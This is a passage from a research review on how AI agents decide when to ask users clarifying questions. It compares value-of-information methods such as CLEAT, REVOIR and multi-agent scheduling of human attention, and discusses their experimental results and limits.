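Longer reasoning alone did little to bring GPT-5.4-mini closer to this standard. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the model with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort and found that it asked very few questions above the low setting. Its answers improved little, and not consistently. Other small reasoning models showed similar trends.

If longer reasoning had resolved the ambiguity, the models would have been right to ask less, and correctness should have risen steadily. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to the question as they first understood it. That seems plausible, but they infer it from behaviour. Longer reasoning also need not reduce exploration in general. In Engländer and colleagues' tests, higher effort made an agent more likely to use a solution it had come across. The finding about questions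 also comes from small models, so it may not hold for the strongest ones.

### An answer is worth what the agent can do with it

The classical value of information assumes that whoever gets the answer will use it perfectly. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead measure a question's value to a particular agent. They stop a conversation partway through and run the rest of it several times with the same hidden goal. In some runs the agent first asks about a chosen detail, such as an arrival deadline. In the others it chooses its own next steps, which may include asking questions. The value of the question is the difference in average final score between the two sets of runs.

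This value can be negative, as in ChatShop, where compulsory questions lowered CodeLlama's score. It can also change as the agent improves. In Battleship, better questions raised Llama-4-Scout's score by 0.026 when it chose its own shots and by 0.056 when a program chose them, though for GPT-4o the difference between the two gains was negligible.

CLEAT uses the paired runs to train a controller that predicts which questions are worth asking, and trains the agent on the same results. With the small model Qwen3-4B, it had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On a travel-planning test it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. Some of the other leads were under one point, and each average came from only three training runs, so ranking first in all ten settings is weaker evidence than it sounds.

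The experiments on the controller are more informative. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller while the agent kept learning, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they tested, which supports the idea that a question's value changes during training. Guiding the training by information gain did worse than guiding it by predicted value in all six settings. In airline and telecom customer service, using information gain did worse than no guidance, possibly because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

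CLEAT needs to replay a conversation from the middle with the same hidden goal, which is only possible with a simulated user. The controller also chooses from a fixed set of questions, so it can't discover new ones.

### Several agents, one person

So far the penalty for asking a question has been the same whenever the agent asks it, but that changes if one person supervises several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search old records for a missing fact, ask the person, or work on other parts of their task. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

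In one example, an agent handling a purchase doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. If it has nothing else to do, it should check earlier orders before asking the person. If it still has to work out import costs, it may do better to ask at once and calculate while it waits, because a search would take time away from the calculation. For one set of costs, with an even chance that the answer is in the records, adding one unit of other work raises from 50% to 75% the chance that the person has to answer. Both agents behave optimally, but counting questions would make the busy one seem more dependent on the person.

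The best order for answering questions also depends on which other tasks are waiting. Suppose task A is urgent and its missing fact is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its fact is probably not there. If only these two tasks are waiting, the person should answer A first. If there is also a third task whose fact can't be in the records, the person should answer B first while the search for A's fact continues. That search will probably succeed, leaving the person free to answer the third task. Wang and colleagues conclude that no priority score calculated from one task alone can always give the right order.

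The paper's own policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Over 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 0.07% above the optimum and 18–31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. In a trial with real language-model agents, every task ended correctly, so success rates would not have distinguished good coordination from bad. However, the model assumes that the controller knows how likely each search is to succeed and that every answer is right.

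### Limits of the standard

Outside a game, these calculations depend on how accurate the model's guesses are. Dong and colleagues' policy applies the same rule as REVOIR to preset questions, each with a fixed penalty. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But in a guessing game played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored −0.96 when the penalty was 0.20 per question, while an agent that never asked scored 0. Under the rule, an agent asks only when it expects to gain, so with accurate estimates it should do no worse on average than one that never asks. The loss suggests the model overestimated what its questions would achieve. Such errors don't always matter, since the same policy beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05.

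REVOIR performed reasonably well when its assumptions about the user were wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the simulated user dismiss a fifth of the questions with replies that REVOIR did not account for, such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR still gave the most correct answers when its answer was final. A better test would use real users, but so far the evidence from people is limited. Nine annotators read finished conversations and judged whether the user would have been satisfied, and their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases.

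A researcher also has to decide what the user's time is worth before calling an agent's questions excessive. With word limits of 100 and 50, REVOIR asked 1.9 questions when its answer was final. It followed the same rational rule with limits four times as high but asked 5.6 questions, and correctness rose only from 0.537 to 0.553.

People's own choices might supply one. Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted a model in which the chance of asking rises with expected regret. Expected regret is how much the best available action is expected to lose compared with full information, which is 0.3 in the Santa example. One fitted parameter is the level of regret at which a person is as likely to ask as to act. However, this measures the asker's reluctance, which may differ from the burden on whoever has to answer.

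The last weakness is that Grand and colleagues' timing rule, REVOIR, and Dong and colleagues' policy all look only one step ahead. On the 3-by-3 board, asking whether the ship is horizontal seemed useless because it did not improve the next shot. But suppose the Captain has just one question and then plays perfectly until both squares of the ship are hit. This takes 3.83 shots on average after asking about the centre but 3.5 after asking about the direction, because once the first shot hits, the Captain has at most two neighbouring squares to try. Information gain therefore picks a better question here than a one-step calculation of value does. Looking further ahead quickly requires too much computation, so an agent that asked about the direction could look irrational by this one-step standard even though it had chosen better.
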